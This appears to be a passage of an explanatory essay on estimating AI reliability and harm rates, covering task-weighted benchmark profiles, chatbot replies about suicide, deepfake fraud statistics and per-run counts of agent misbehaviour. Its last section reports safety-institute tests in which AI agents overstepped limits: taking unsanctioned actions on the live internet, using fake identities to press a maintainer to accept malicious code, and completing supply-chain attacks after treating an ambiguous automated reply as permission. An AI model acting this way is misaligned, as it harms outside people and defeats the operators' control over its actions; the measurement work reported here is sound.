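| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% | 81% |

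Reading makes up 85% of this profile only because the reading tests were larger. A programmer who used any of these models mainly for Python would see it fail about half the time. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say the weights are meant to demonstrate the method and aren't suitable for a real deployment.

The paper reports an expected reliability of about 0.80 to 0.87 for the next task, with Sonnet 4.5 highest and GPT-4o close behind. That doesn't fit the table, where GPT-4o scores 0.68. The starting assumptions can't explain the gap, because their expected weight is at most about 25 tests, while the profile implies several thousand reading questions. The paper also describes its graphs as showing Haiku 3.5 worst on the reading exam, but the table has it best. The graphs and the table may come from different data, so the range of 0.80 to 0.87 is better treated as an illustration than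 as a measurement of these models.

The reliability falls quickly as the number of tasks grows.

| Success rate per task | Next 5 tasks without failure | Next 10 | Next 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 0.87 | 50% | 25% | 6% |

A difference of seven percentage points on one task more than doubles the chance of completing ten without a failure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest that a hospital asking a few critical questions and a compliance team checking a long series of clauses might therefore prefer different models. The uncertainty in their estimates is greatest at around six tasks. It shrinks over longer sequences because the model is almost certain to fail at least once.

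They also compared HIP-LLM with three other statistical methods on a simulated system whose true success rate was 0.586. With 1,900 simulated tasks, every method came within 0.02 of the truth, even when it used the wrong weights. This was a weak test of the weights, because the wrong ones happened to give nearly the same average as the right ones. With 19,000 tasks, two of HIP-LLM's reported medians fall below its 90% interval, which is impossible, so at least one column of those results must contain a mistake.

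### A rate for each kind of user

HIP-LLM can calculate a separate rate for every profile. Zhao, who is also the corresponding author of the HIP-LLM paper, concludes that a model has no single reliability and that evaluators have to say which users a figure applies to. The shutdown software likewise had a different failure rate at each plant.

He cites, for example, GPT-4o's performance on the two reading tests. Both involve answering questions about a passage, so someone compiling a profile might easily list them as one task. The next table shows how the success rates of GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 change with the mix.

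| Share of questions from the reading exam | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 89% |
| 52% | 72% | 87% |
| 90% | 59% | 85% |

The two models are almost equally good for someone who mostly asks yes/no questions, but GPT-4o fails nearly three times as often as Sonnet 4.5 for someone who mostly asks exam questions. The mixes are hypothetical, so the example shows that the profile can matter a great deal but not that real users differ this much.

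Pooling different users also distorts predictions about sequences of tasks. Suppose that half of GPT-4o's users ask only yes/no questions and half ask only exam questions. Then 62% of the first group and 5% of the second will get five correct answers in a row, or 34% of all users. The pooled success rate of 73% gives the right number of failures, but it implies that only 21% of users will get five correct answers in a row, because the calculation applies the same failure rate to every user.

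Users can also differ in what they count as a failure. Zhao cites Zhou and colleagues, who found in several families of models that models adapted to follow instructions were right more often, but declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, declines 15% and gets 5% wrong, its failure rate is 20% for someone who needs an answer every time and 5% for someone who minds only wrong answers. This is less of a problem for an accident rate, because people are more likely to agree about whether an accident has happened.

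The wording of a question matters too. Zhao reports that Sclar and colleagues changed the format of test prompts without changing their meaning, and found that the accuracy of one version of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, could vary by as much as 76 percentage points. A profile that lists only "question about a missed dose" omits this variation. If the model handles 95% of people's wordings correctly, a test with a single wording will record either no failures or only failures. Zhao wants evaluators to sample people's wordings in proportion to how often each one occurs. He acknowledges that the Llama 2 result doesn't show how often real users run into a bad format.

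Zhao's main example of a finished claim is about an imaginary chatbot that answers billing questions for a company's customers. The company will accept the chatbot only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations about billing disputes end in a serious failure, such as materially wrong advice or the disclosure of private account details. The invented test results put the rate at 1.8%, with an upper bound of 2.9%, so the company can't accept the chatbot yet. About 13 failures in 720 independent conversations would give those numbers. With 27 failures in 1,500 conversations, the estimate would still be 1.8%, but the upper bound would fall just below 2.5%.

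That is much less testing than airlines or reactors require, because the company will tolerate a fairly high rate. It also has one service, one group of customers and a clear list of what counts as serious. Zhao presents his proposal as a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested all of it on a real service.

The argument doesn't rule out a pooled rate for a public chatbot, since "everyone who used it last year" is also a specified group of users. A more personal rate is harder to estimate, because a single user has too few conversations to measure a rare harm. Zhao suggests borrowing information from larger groups, as HIP-LLM does between subdomains, but someone must then decide which users are alike, which is the reference class problem again.

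### What usage studies can contribute

AI companies' published research on how people use their chatbots could provide weights based on real conversations, to replace weights based on the size of test sets. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues attribute *How people use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, to OpenAI and call it the most comprehensive data on how groups of users use ChatGPT. They also mention Clio, an Anthropic system that collects statistics on the tasks people bring to AI while protecting their privacy. Studies that separate groups of users could also supply a profile for each group.

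They would provide only half of the formula. The other half is a failure rate for each category, and it has to use the same categories. Suppose that our chatbot's medical share is 5% if we count only questions about illness and treatment, and 20% if we add exercise, diet and sleep. Suppose also that the additional conversations are as safe as drafting. The broad category then has a rate of

(5 × 50 + 15 × 1) / 20 = 13.25

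harms per million, and the pooled rate is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 13.25, or 3.45, exactly as before. But an analyst who took the 20% from a usage study and the 50 from a test on questions about illness would get 10.8. Nothing about the chatbot or its users would have changed.

The task shares and accident rates must also use the same unit. If medical conversations average eight messages and drafting conversations four, then a medical share of 5% of conversations is 9.5% of messages. Weighting per-conversation rates by the share of messages would raise the pooled rate from 3.45 to about 5.7. A usage study of one company's chatbot may also be a poor guide to another's, particularly if one has more programmers among its users.

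For these reasons, the company that runs the tests is probably the best source of weights, since it can sort its logs and test questions with the same rules. An outside researcher with a published usage study can still calculate a range and check how much the answer depends on the doubtful shares.

### Tasks that are not on the list

Any list of a chatbot's uses will leave some out. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) says that a description of how people use a system must include "the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical". Musa's method partly allows for this, because the tester can give extra tests to operations that are rare but critical. But the tester can do this only for known operations, and the engineers of Fone Follower knew all of its operations.

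A chatbot's evaluator can add a category for everything else. Its share is easy to estimate from the proportion of sampled conversations that fit nowhere on the list, but its harm rate is harder to estimate. If 1% of conversations are unlisted and they cause 500 harms per million, they add 5 harms per million to the pooled rate, more than drafting and medical advice together added at the start. An evaluator who assumed that unlisted conversations were no worse than average would miss most of this harm.

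The remedy is to test a random sample of the unlisted conversations along with the rest, which requires access to real conversations. Made-up tests can't cover them because the test writers have to think of each task first. Even a random sample may miss a use that occurs once in a million conversations. If that use were dangerous enough, the measured rate would be too low, though the true rate would still be well defined.

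Tests designed to find problems are still useful, provided the evaluator corrects for how the tasks were selected. Suppose the chatbot's maker gives half of its 1,000 tests to medical advice, which is only 5% of use, and half to drafting, which is the other 95%. The model fails 50 of the 500 drafting tests and 25 of the 500 medical tests. The raw failure rate is 7.5%, but weighting by use gives 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 5%, or 9.75%. Zhao warns that reweighting can't account for tasks that nobody tested.

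He also explains why counting the faults found in testing is not a substitute. The faults that Littlewood and Strigini described as each appearing about once in 5,000 years come from Adams's study of nine large IBM products. Removing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that appears every five years.

### When people change what they ask

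As models improve, people bring them new tasks and harder versions of old ones. HIP-LLM keeps the test results separate from the task weights, so if the mix of listed tasks changes but the model doesn't, an evaluator can update the weights without repeating the tests.

Changes within a category are harder to notice. Suppose an evaluator lists "reading comprehension" as one task and tests GPT-4o on a sample in which 10% of questions are like those on the school exam. The success rate is 87%. If users then move to a mix with 90% exam questions, the success rate drops to 59%, but reading comprehension still makes up the same share of use. The evaluator would detect the drop only by running new tests on recent questions.

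Zhao therefore wants every profile to carry a date and a list of changes that would trigger a new assessment. He suggests light monitoring between fuller rounds of testing. He doesn't estimate how fast people's use of chatbots changes, so it's unclear how often the fuller rounds would be needed. The questions people ask a narrow service such as billing support may stay much the same for a year, while a public chatbot's profile could go out of date after one popular new feature.

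### Failures that come together

HIP-LLM assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently, which is most plausible when each one begins in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. Within a long conversation, an early misunderstanding can make all the later tasks fail. This dependence can change the chance of a sequence without failures even if the average failure rate stays the same. With a success rate of 0.80 and independent tasks, 11% of ten-task sequences have no failures. If each sequence succeeded or failed as a whole, 80% would have no failures.

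Zhao also warns that dependence reduces the amount of information in a test, as it did in the news study. If 2,000 responces come from 200 conversations of ten responses each, and the correlation between responses in a conversation is 0.3, the usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. The evaluator then has the equivalent of about 540 independent responses, and the margin of error is nearly twice what a calculation that assumed independence would give.

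Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues looked at the effect of memory by asking about 300 yes/no reading questions in one continuous session. They then raised the assumed success rate for those questions from 0.915 to 0.940 and 0.945 to represent the influence of the earlier conversation. Because these questions are 41% of the profile, the larger increase raises the overall success rate by only about 1.2 percentage points. They take this as a sign that their conclusions are robust, but changing the average success rate doesn't test the effect of clustered failures, which would make the intervals too narrow.

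Both papers exclude AI agents, whose tasks consist of many linked actions. Zhao suggests that the unit for an agent might be a whole mission, and that an evaluator would have to look for harmful side effects even when the final answer was correct.

### Failures that harm nobody

A failed Python test or a wrong answer in a school reading exam doesn't injure anyone. For this reason, Zhao distinguishes reliability from safety, and so do Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. Dobbe makes the same distinction. The evaluator also partly decides what counts as a failure. When Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allowed Sonnet 4.5 three attempts at each of 257 basic Python tasks instead of one, its success rate rose from 47.1% to 49.4%.

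To get from a failure rate to an accident rate, we need to know how often each kind of failure leads to harm:

accident rate = sum over tasks of share of use × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm

The chatbot's earlier harm rates could have come from the following invented figures.

| | Drafting | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that a failure causes harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
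| Harms per million conversations | 1 | 50 |

The chatbot fails half as often at medical advice as at other tasks, but medical advice causes 50 times as many accidents per use. If medical advice grows from 5% to 20% of use, the overall failure rate falls from 9.75% to 9%, while the accident rate rises from 3.45 to 10.8 per million uses. A company that tracked only failures would correctly report that its chatbot had become more reliable, even though the accident rate had roughly tripled.

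The formula works equally well if the evaluator measures harm directly instead of failures. But to estimate the medical rate to within about 20%, the company would need to count roughly 100 harms. At 50 harms per million conversations, it would have to find out what happened to the users after two million medical conversations.

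## Harm rates for suicide conversations and deepfake fraud

Researchers outside a chatbot company can't follow up with its users to count accidents. But they may be able to tell whether one kind of harm is becoming more or less common per use, across all the systems that can cause it.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) set out a way to estimate harm rates from public data. They tried it on five kinds of harm and got an answer for two, harmful chatbot replies about suicide and crashes of driverless vehicles. They concluded that the public data were too poor for cyberattacks, deepfake investment scams and wrongful arrests based on facial recognition. Cyberattacks and scams are deliberate, so a rate for them is a harm rate but not an accident rate.

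### Questions with a countable answer

The method starts with a question of the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" S is the group at risk, O is what exposes it to the harm, R is the harmful event and T is the period. S and O together define the exposure. An analyst who asked about teenagers instead of all users would get a different rate, but readers would know which group it applied to.

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence:

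1. Read the figure from an authoritative source, such as compulsory crash reports.
2. Combine several partial sources into an estimate.
3. Ask experts for a plausible range.
4. Abstain, if the top of the experts' range is more than 100 times the bottom or the experts can't agree.

For driverless vehicles, compulsory federal reports directly recorded the harm, with 537 incidents of injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues took the mileage from the second tier, combining an industry association's totals with Waymo's announcements to get about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate fell from about 9.4 incidents per million miles to about 5.5. The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles, which the researchers set midway between 49% and 68%. Within that range, the 2025 rate would be between about 4 and 7.5, still below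 the 2024 rate.

The directions of the two trends then give a label.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the analyst can't tell which way one of the trends is going, the harm is "unclassifiable".

Comparing two periods avoids some problems with the data. If a source misses nine in ten harms in both years, the percentage change between the years will still be right. But the labels don't indicate how large a harm is, and a harm labelled "mitigating" can still hurt more people every year.

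### Suicide conversations in 2024 and 2025

Mengesha and colleagues asked in how many conversations each year a US user seeks support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to users of all chatbots in both 2024 and 2025. They estimated the number of US chatbot users from ChatGPT's worldwide total, the 18% of its users who live in the United States, and its share of web traffic to AI chatbots. Their estimate grew from about 34 million US users a week in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.

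We can roughly reproduce their exposure figure for 2024 by taking an average of 53 million users a week:

53 million × 0.0015 × 52 weeks ≈ 4.1 million

Based on OpenAI's test results, they also assumed that the share of conversations with a harmful reply was 60% through July 2025, while GPT-4o was the usual model; 20% in August and September, after the release of GPT-5; and 8% from October, after an update.

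| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

Harm per conversation fell by almost half while exposure tripled, so the label is "mitigating", even though the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds.

With the same inputs, the number of harmful conversations was about 270,000 in January 2025, over 600,000 in July and about 125,000 in December. If the assumptions are right, harm was lower at the end of 2025 than at the beginning, even though the total for 2025 was higher than for 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

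They give "mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6% and "escalating" 9.8%. A program calculates these weights by drawing random values for harm and exposure, allowing the harm estimates to be wrong by a factor of about two and the exposure estimates by about 1.5. Harm per conversation falls in roughly 82% of the draws, rises in 14% and barely changes in the rest. The program subtracts 14 from 82 and uses the result, 68%, as the level of confidence in the trend's direction. It then divides that 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in the ratio of 82 to 14 and assigns the remaining 32% to "unclassifiable".

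The 58.6% is therefore lower than the plain probability of a fall, which is about 82% on these inputs. Neither number is likely to be accurate to the nearest percentage point, because the factors of two and 1.5 are rough judgements. Harm and exposure are also drawn independently, although Mengesha and colleagues calculated one from the other.

### Testing the fall from 60% to 33%

The 0.15% figure is doubtful for three reasons. It is a share of users, so someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once. It covers planning and intent, while the question is about anyone seeking support. It also dates from October 2025, and people used ChatGPT differently in 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports that practical advice has since become the most common kind of request.

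Such rare conversations are also difficult to detect. Suppose 1,500 users in every million are at risk, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so the measured share would be about 0.23% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a great deal. It has also found that when content gets past its blocks, it is usually because a classifier has underestimated how serious the content is.

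None of this affects the fall from 60% to 33%, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harmful conversations as a share of all suicide conversations. If the true figure for 2024 were half of 0.15%, there would have been 2 million suicide conversations that year, 1.2 million of them harmful, and the share would still be 60%. The fall depends almost entirely on the assumed shares of harmful replies.

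The real rate could be far lower than those shares, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. It states that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If the real rate were a tenth of the assumed rate in both years, there would have been 240,000 harmful conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The trend would be the same, but a regulator might see the problem very differently.

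The assumed fall from 20% to 8%, a 60% reduction, has some support from real use. OpenAI estimates that after the October update, replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often. The earlier fall, from 60% to 20%, has less support. Clinicians who graded replies to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, but the full fall from 60% to 8% would be an 87% reduction. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so their figure is also uncertain.

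Mengesha and colleagues also assumed that every company's chatbot improved when ChatGPT did. They point out that this assumption matters more because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and that Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini. The next table recalculates the 2025 share with less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Harmful share in 2025 |
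|---|---|
| As published | 33% |
| Other companies' chatbots stayed at 60% | About 43% |
| No improvement until October, then 52% fewer harmful replies | About 49% |
| Both, with the October improvement only at OpenAI | About 53% |

All four are lower than the 60% for 2024, so "mitigating" is probably the right label. But the improvement could be much smaller than the published figures show, and an analyst who started from the last row would have little reason to be confident that there was any improvement.

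### From a harmful reply to a death

A harmful reply is an error that may not lead to injury, because some users will ignore it. Other users may be badly hurt by an answer that a grader would consider acceptable. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the Wall Street Journal linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting. These reports don't establish that the conversations caused the deaths.

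Counting every death among such users would not settle the question either. Many people who talk to a chatbot about suicide were already at risk. Some would die even if it always replied well, and others may be alive because of what it said. Researchers would need a comparison group, as in the aspirin trials.

The link to a chatbot may also go unnoticed. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025. Her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Her mother learned only months later, after a friend asked to see her laptop, that she had been confiding in ChatGPT.

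### Press reports of the same harm

Mengesha and colleagues also searched two databases of press reports for harmful conversations about suicide. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated how many harms each entry described, and its estimates totaled 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two of the 2025 entries account for nearly all of the increase. One is about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the 2025 total partly repeats that estimate.

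The other database, run by the OECD, had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, Mengesha and colleagues counted one person harmed in 2024 and four in 2025.

Each of these counts grew faster than the estimated threefold growth in exposure. Dividing them by exposure would make the harm look "escalating", the opposite of what OpenAI's data showed. But the counts are tiny, and the method's rule is that analysts shouldn't report a trend from a database with fewer than three matches in either period. Journalists may also have paid more attention to the subject after the first lawsuits. Mengesha and colleagues use the databases only to set a minimum for the harm, and a minimum of 10,014 makes no difference to an estimate of 4 million.

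### Rates from companies' own conversations

The companies that run chatbots can measure harmful conversations more directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study looked for conversations that might leave users with a distorted view of reality, or lead them to judge or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. It calls these effects disempowerment.

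The table puts its results beside OpenAI's.

| What the company measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Weekly ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| ChatGPT messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who may be unusually attached to it | 0.15% |
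| Claude conversations with a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% |
| Claude conversations with signs that this had happened | 0.048% |
| Claude conversations with signs of distorted actions | 0.018% |

The first three rows describe users' state, not anything ChatGPT did to them. They estimate exposure, and a harm rate would need a count of bad outcomes to divide by them. The last two rows are closer to a harm rate. The 0.048% represents about 720 conversations, enough for a narrow interval of 0.045% to 0.052%. That interval accounts for chance but not for misclassified conversations, and the study could only find harm that showed up in what people typed.

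We can't use the table to compare the two companies, because they counted different things and divided by different units. Each company's pooled rate also depends on its mix of uses. For example, about 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential for some kind of disempowerment, a much higher rate than in many other subjects.

A conversation may also be the wrong unit for measuring harm. OpenAI notes that signs of risk can be spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversations. Someone might reveal an intention in one chat and ask a harmless-looking question in another, and a reviewer who saw only the second chat would find nothing wrong with a direct answer.

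OpenAI's newer figures come from tests. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in roughly 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large improvement if the models all faced the same simulations, but it doesn't show how often real users get a bad reply. It also can't update the earlier figure that 0.15% of weekly users express suicidal plans or intent to ChatGPT. NPR was still using that figure in August 2026, when it applied it to 900 million weekly users and estimated that the group included more than 1.35 million people a week.

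Mengesha and colleagues suggest a separate analysis for teenagers, who feature in most of the well-known cases. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* describes OpenAI's first report on teenage use, published in October 2026. Average time per day could be a denominator, but an analyst would still need to know how many of the teenagers' conversations were about suicide and how ChatGPT replied.

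Outsiders can test the safeguards without access to real conversations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account sent no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. The institute's parent organisation, Common Sense Media, said some of the accounts had been linked for long enough. The testers found a possible fault in the alerts, but their results can't show how many real teenagers were in danger when an alert failed.

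### Cyberattacks, scams and wrongful arrests

For cyberattacks, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial firms that face AI-enabled attacks suffer a data breach as a result. They started with annual reports from the telecoms company Verizon. Recorded breaches at financial firms with at least 1,000 employees fell from 117 to 50 between the year to October 2024 and the year to October 2025, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of those sector-wide records didn't include the firm's size, so the real number at large firms could have risen or fallen.

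The data for the denominator were worse. Of the incidents Verizon recorded at large firms, 87% were breaches in the first year and 96% in the second. This is probably because firms handle failed attacks themselves and Verizon never learns of them, not because nearly all attacks succeed. Verizon's data also don't show which breaches involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that attackers now use it in practically all sophisticated attacks, but that assumption reduces the question to whether breaches are becoming more common.

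AI companies can see some of the attempts. The 2026 Verizon report includes Anthropic's data on 793 people or groups that broke Anthropic's rules, and the median one asked for help with about 15 attack techniques. But Anthropic usually can't see whether an attack succeeded, and it has no record of attackers who use other developers' models.

Deepfakes are images, video or audio that AI has generated or altered, often to imitate a real person. Mengesha and colleagues used complaints that Americans made to the FBI to study investment scams that use deepfakes.

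| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about investment fraud | 48,000 | 73,000 |
| Reported losses | $6.57 billion | $8.65 billion |
| Complaints about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI links to synthetic media | 42,000 | 62,000 |
| Investment fraud complaints that mention AI | No figure | 4,400 |

The number of deepfake scams reported in 2025 could therefore be from about 4,400 to 62,000, depending on how often victims recognised a deepfake and how often the cryptocurrency frauds used one. Most victims probably don't complain. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of fraud victims report the fraud to a government body or a consumer organisation. If the same share of cryptocurrency fraud victims complained in 2025, there were more than a million of them that year.

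Mengesha and colleagues wanted to measure exposure by the number of scam attempts, including failed ones. Security companies report rapid growth, such as a 1,300% rise in deepfake fraud attempts against contact centres, but their figures cover different places and kinds of attack. Harm and exposure probably both rose, but nobody could say which rose faster, so the result was "unclassifiable".

Accidental harms can also lack a denominator. Civil liberties lawyers had documented only two wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors in each of 2022, 2023 and 2024, and those were the cases that reached the courts or the press. State and local police publish no overall count of their facial recognition searches. Mengesha and colleagues instead measured exposure by the share of jurisdictions that have the technology, but the last survey was from 2020, and their projection for 2025 runs from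 25% to 56%. Even an exact share would be a poor measure, because a police force that doubled its searches would still count as one jurisdiction.

### GitHub stars as a measure of deepfake use

Abraham and colleagues, who had official mileage for driverless cars, had nothing like it for deepfakes. They estimated exposure from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can mark a project they like with a star. They took eight popular deepfake projects and reduced the value of each star by half every 24 months, because old software falls out of use:

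exposure index = sum over all stars of (1/2)^(age in months / 24)

A project with 10,000 new stars and 10,000 two-year-old ones would count as 15,000.

They compared this index with 296 deepfake incidents reported in the press from March 2017 to September 2025, and used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. The adjusted level of reported incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months, although the raw count didn't surge until 2023.

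The timing of the rise hardly changed when Abraham and colleagues tried half-lives of 6 and 12 months, so it depends little on how quickly the stars lose value. But stars may be a bad measure of use at any half-life. A hobbyist can star a project and never run it, while a criminal can make thousands of fake videos without visiting GitHub. Commercial deepfake services don't appear in the index. If scammers moved to those services, incidents per star would rise even if each fake video was no more likely to fool anyone. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

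Better data on deepfake fraud will be hard to get. Only a few companies run driverless cars, and they need government permits, so a regulator can require them to report their mileage. Programmers had copied the deepfake tools thousands of times before anyone tried to govern them, so regulators have no operator to ask for usage figures.

### Choosing what to divide by

Even a complete record of scam attempts might not give a useful rate, because scammers decide how many attempts to make. Suppose a gang phones 1,000 carefully chosen people and defrauds 10 of them. It then uses AI to phone 100,000 people at random and defrauds 100. The success rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but there are ten times as many victims and nobody has become better at spotting scams. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which they suggest would mean people are learning to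 avoid deepfake scams. It could equally mean that scammers are targeting more people and choosing them less carefully.

Driverless cars don't have this problem to the same degree, because an analyst can see where they drove and adjust the human benchmark.

For fraud, it may be better to divide by the population, as CPSC does for electrocutions. About 249 million American adults use the internet, and that number has hardly changed. The cryptocurrency complaints in the table come to about 170 per million online adults in 2024 and 250 in 2025. This rate helps show whether fraud is doing more damage to the public, which a police force needs to know when deciding how many investigators to hire. It doesn't measure how dangerous a single scam call is, and part of the increase could come from victims becoming more willing to complain.

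Mengesha and colleagues mention the population as background but prefer the number of attempts, because it reflects the danger each person faces. They suggest that surveys asking people whether scammers have contacted them could help measure a related crime, fraud using cloned voices. Such surveys would pick up many failed attempts that no one reports to the police, but would miss calls in which the victim still believes the voice was real.

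## Unauthorised actions by AI agents, counted per run

An AI agent carries out a task by using software tools to take a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. A run is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. Whoever launches an agent can log every run, so runs should be much easier to count than scam attempts.

Agents sometimes take actions that nobody authorised. Most known cases harmed no one, so they are incidents rather than accidents, but they are the closest thing to accident data for agents. An analyst can count the runs with at least one unauthorised action or count every such action, and can divide by runs or by hours. These choices can change both the size of the rate and whether it appears to rise or fall.

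### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models, gave agents a hacking exercise. Each agent had to break into a simulated company network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models and let the agents use the real internet so they could download tools.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so there were no accidents, and by the rule of three the accident rate could have been as high as 2.5% of runs.

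Ten of the 122 runs included at least one unauthorised action, which gives an estimated chance of 8.2% per run, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. The runs included 19 unauthorised actions in total, an average of 15.6 per 100 runs.

The action rate depends heavily on how the analyst divides up an agent's behaviour. If an agent creates three fake identities and posts a comment from each, the analyst could count one action, three or six. The rate also depends on the worst runs. A summary of AISI's technical report, apparently by a reader of Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), attributes seven of the 19 actions to a single run. If that is right, leaving out that run would cut the action rate by more than a third, to 9.9 per 100 runs, while the share of runs with an unsanctioned action would fall only to 7.4%. The share of runs is the steadier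 measure, but it gives a single stray message the same weight as prolonged deception.

The next table divides the results by model. The intervals use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share of runs (95% interval) | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% (11–35%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% (0.5–15%) | 2 |
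| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% (0–8%) | 0 |

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, so the pooled rate of 8.2% depends mostly on how many of the runs AISI gave to that model. If we weight the seven models equally, the rate is (20.9 + 2.9) / 7, or 3.4%. That is below the interval for the pooled rate because the interval accounts for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of models.

Someone also has to decide what counts as unauthorised. OpenAI points out, and AISI acknowledges, that the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't cover what the agents could do with their internet access. AISI also found that in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe the task couldn't be solved within its scope. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even when they had what they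 needed to solve the task properly. But a rate from this exercise includes the effect of AISI's mistakes, and another laboratory with better instructions might have seen fewer unauthorised actions from the same models.

### The September simulation

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship model, in a setup that also simulated the internet. It looked for completed supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while the older GPT-5.5 never did.

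If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that would produce both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. With 48 runs each, the interval would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and about 2% to 17% for Sol. The gap between the models would be too large to attribute to chance, though neither rate would be precise.

Sol's 6.3% in September isn't directly comparable with its 3% in July. The July figure covers any unsanctioned action on the real internet, including failed attempts. The September figure covers only successful attacks on simulated targets, which might have been easier to fool than the maintainer who rejected the malicious code in July.

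Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply. A strict analyst would count these attacks as unauthorised, but a lenient one might not, because Astra had asked a fair question and received an ambiguous answer. Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope, so ambiguity can't explain all the attacks.

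### From a test to ordinary use

Neither 8.2% nor 29.2% estimates how often agents misbehave for paying customers, because in both tests AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block hacking. OpenAI describes these classifiers as one of several layers of protection, along with training the model to refuse and looking for abuse afterwards. Many of the actions AISI counted might have been impossible with the public version of the same model.

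Most customers also don't ask an agent to break into a network. The contribution of runs like AISI's to the rate in ordinary use is roughly

share of runs that resemble the test × rate in the test × share of actions that the safeguards let through

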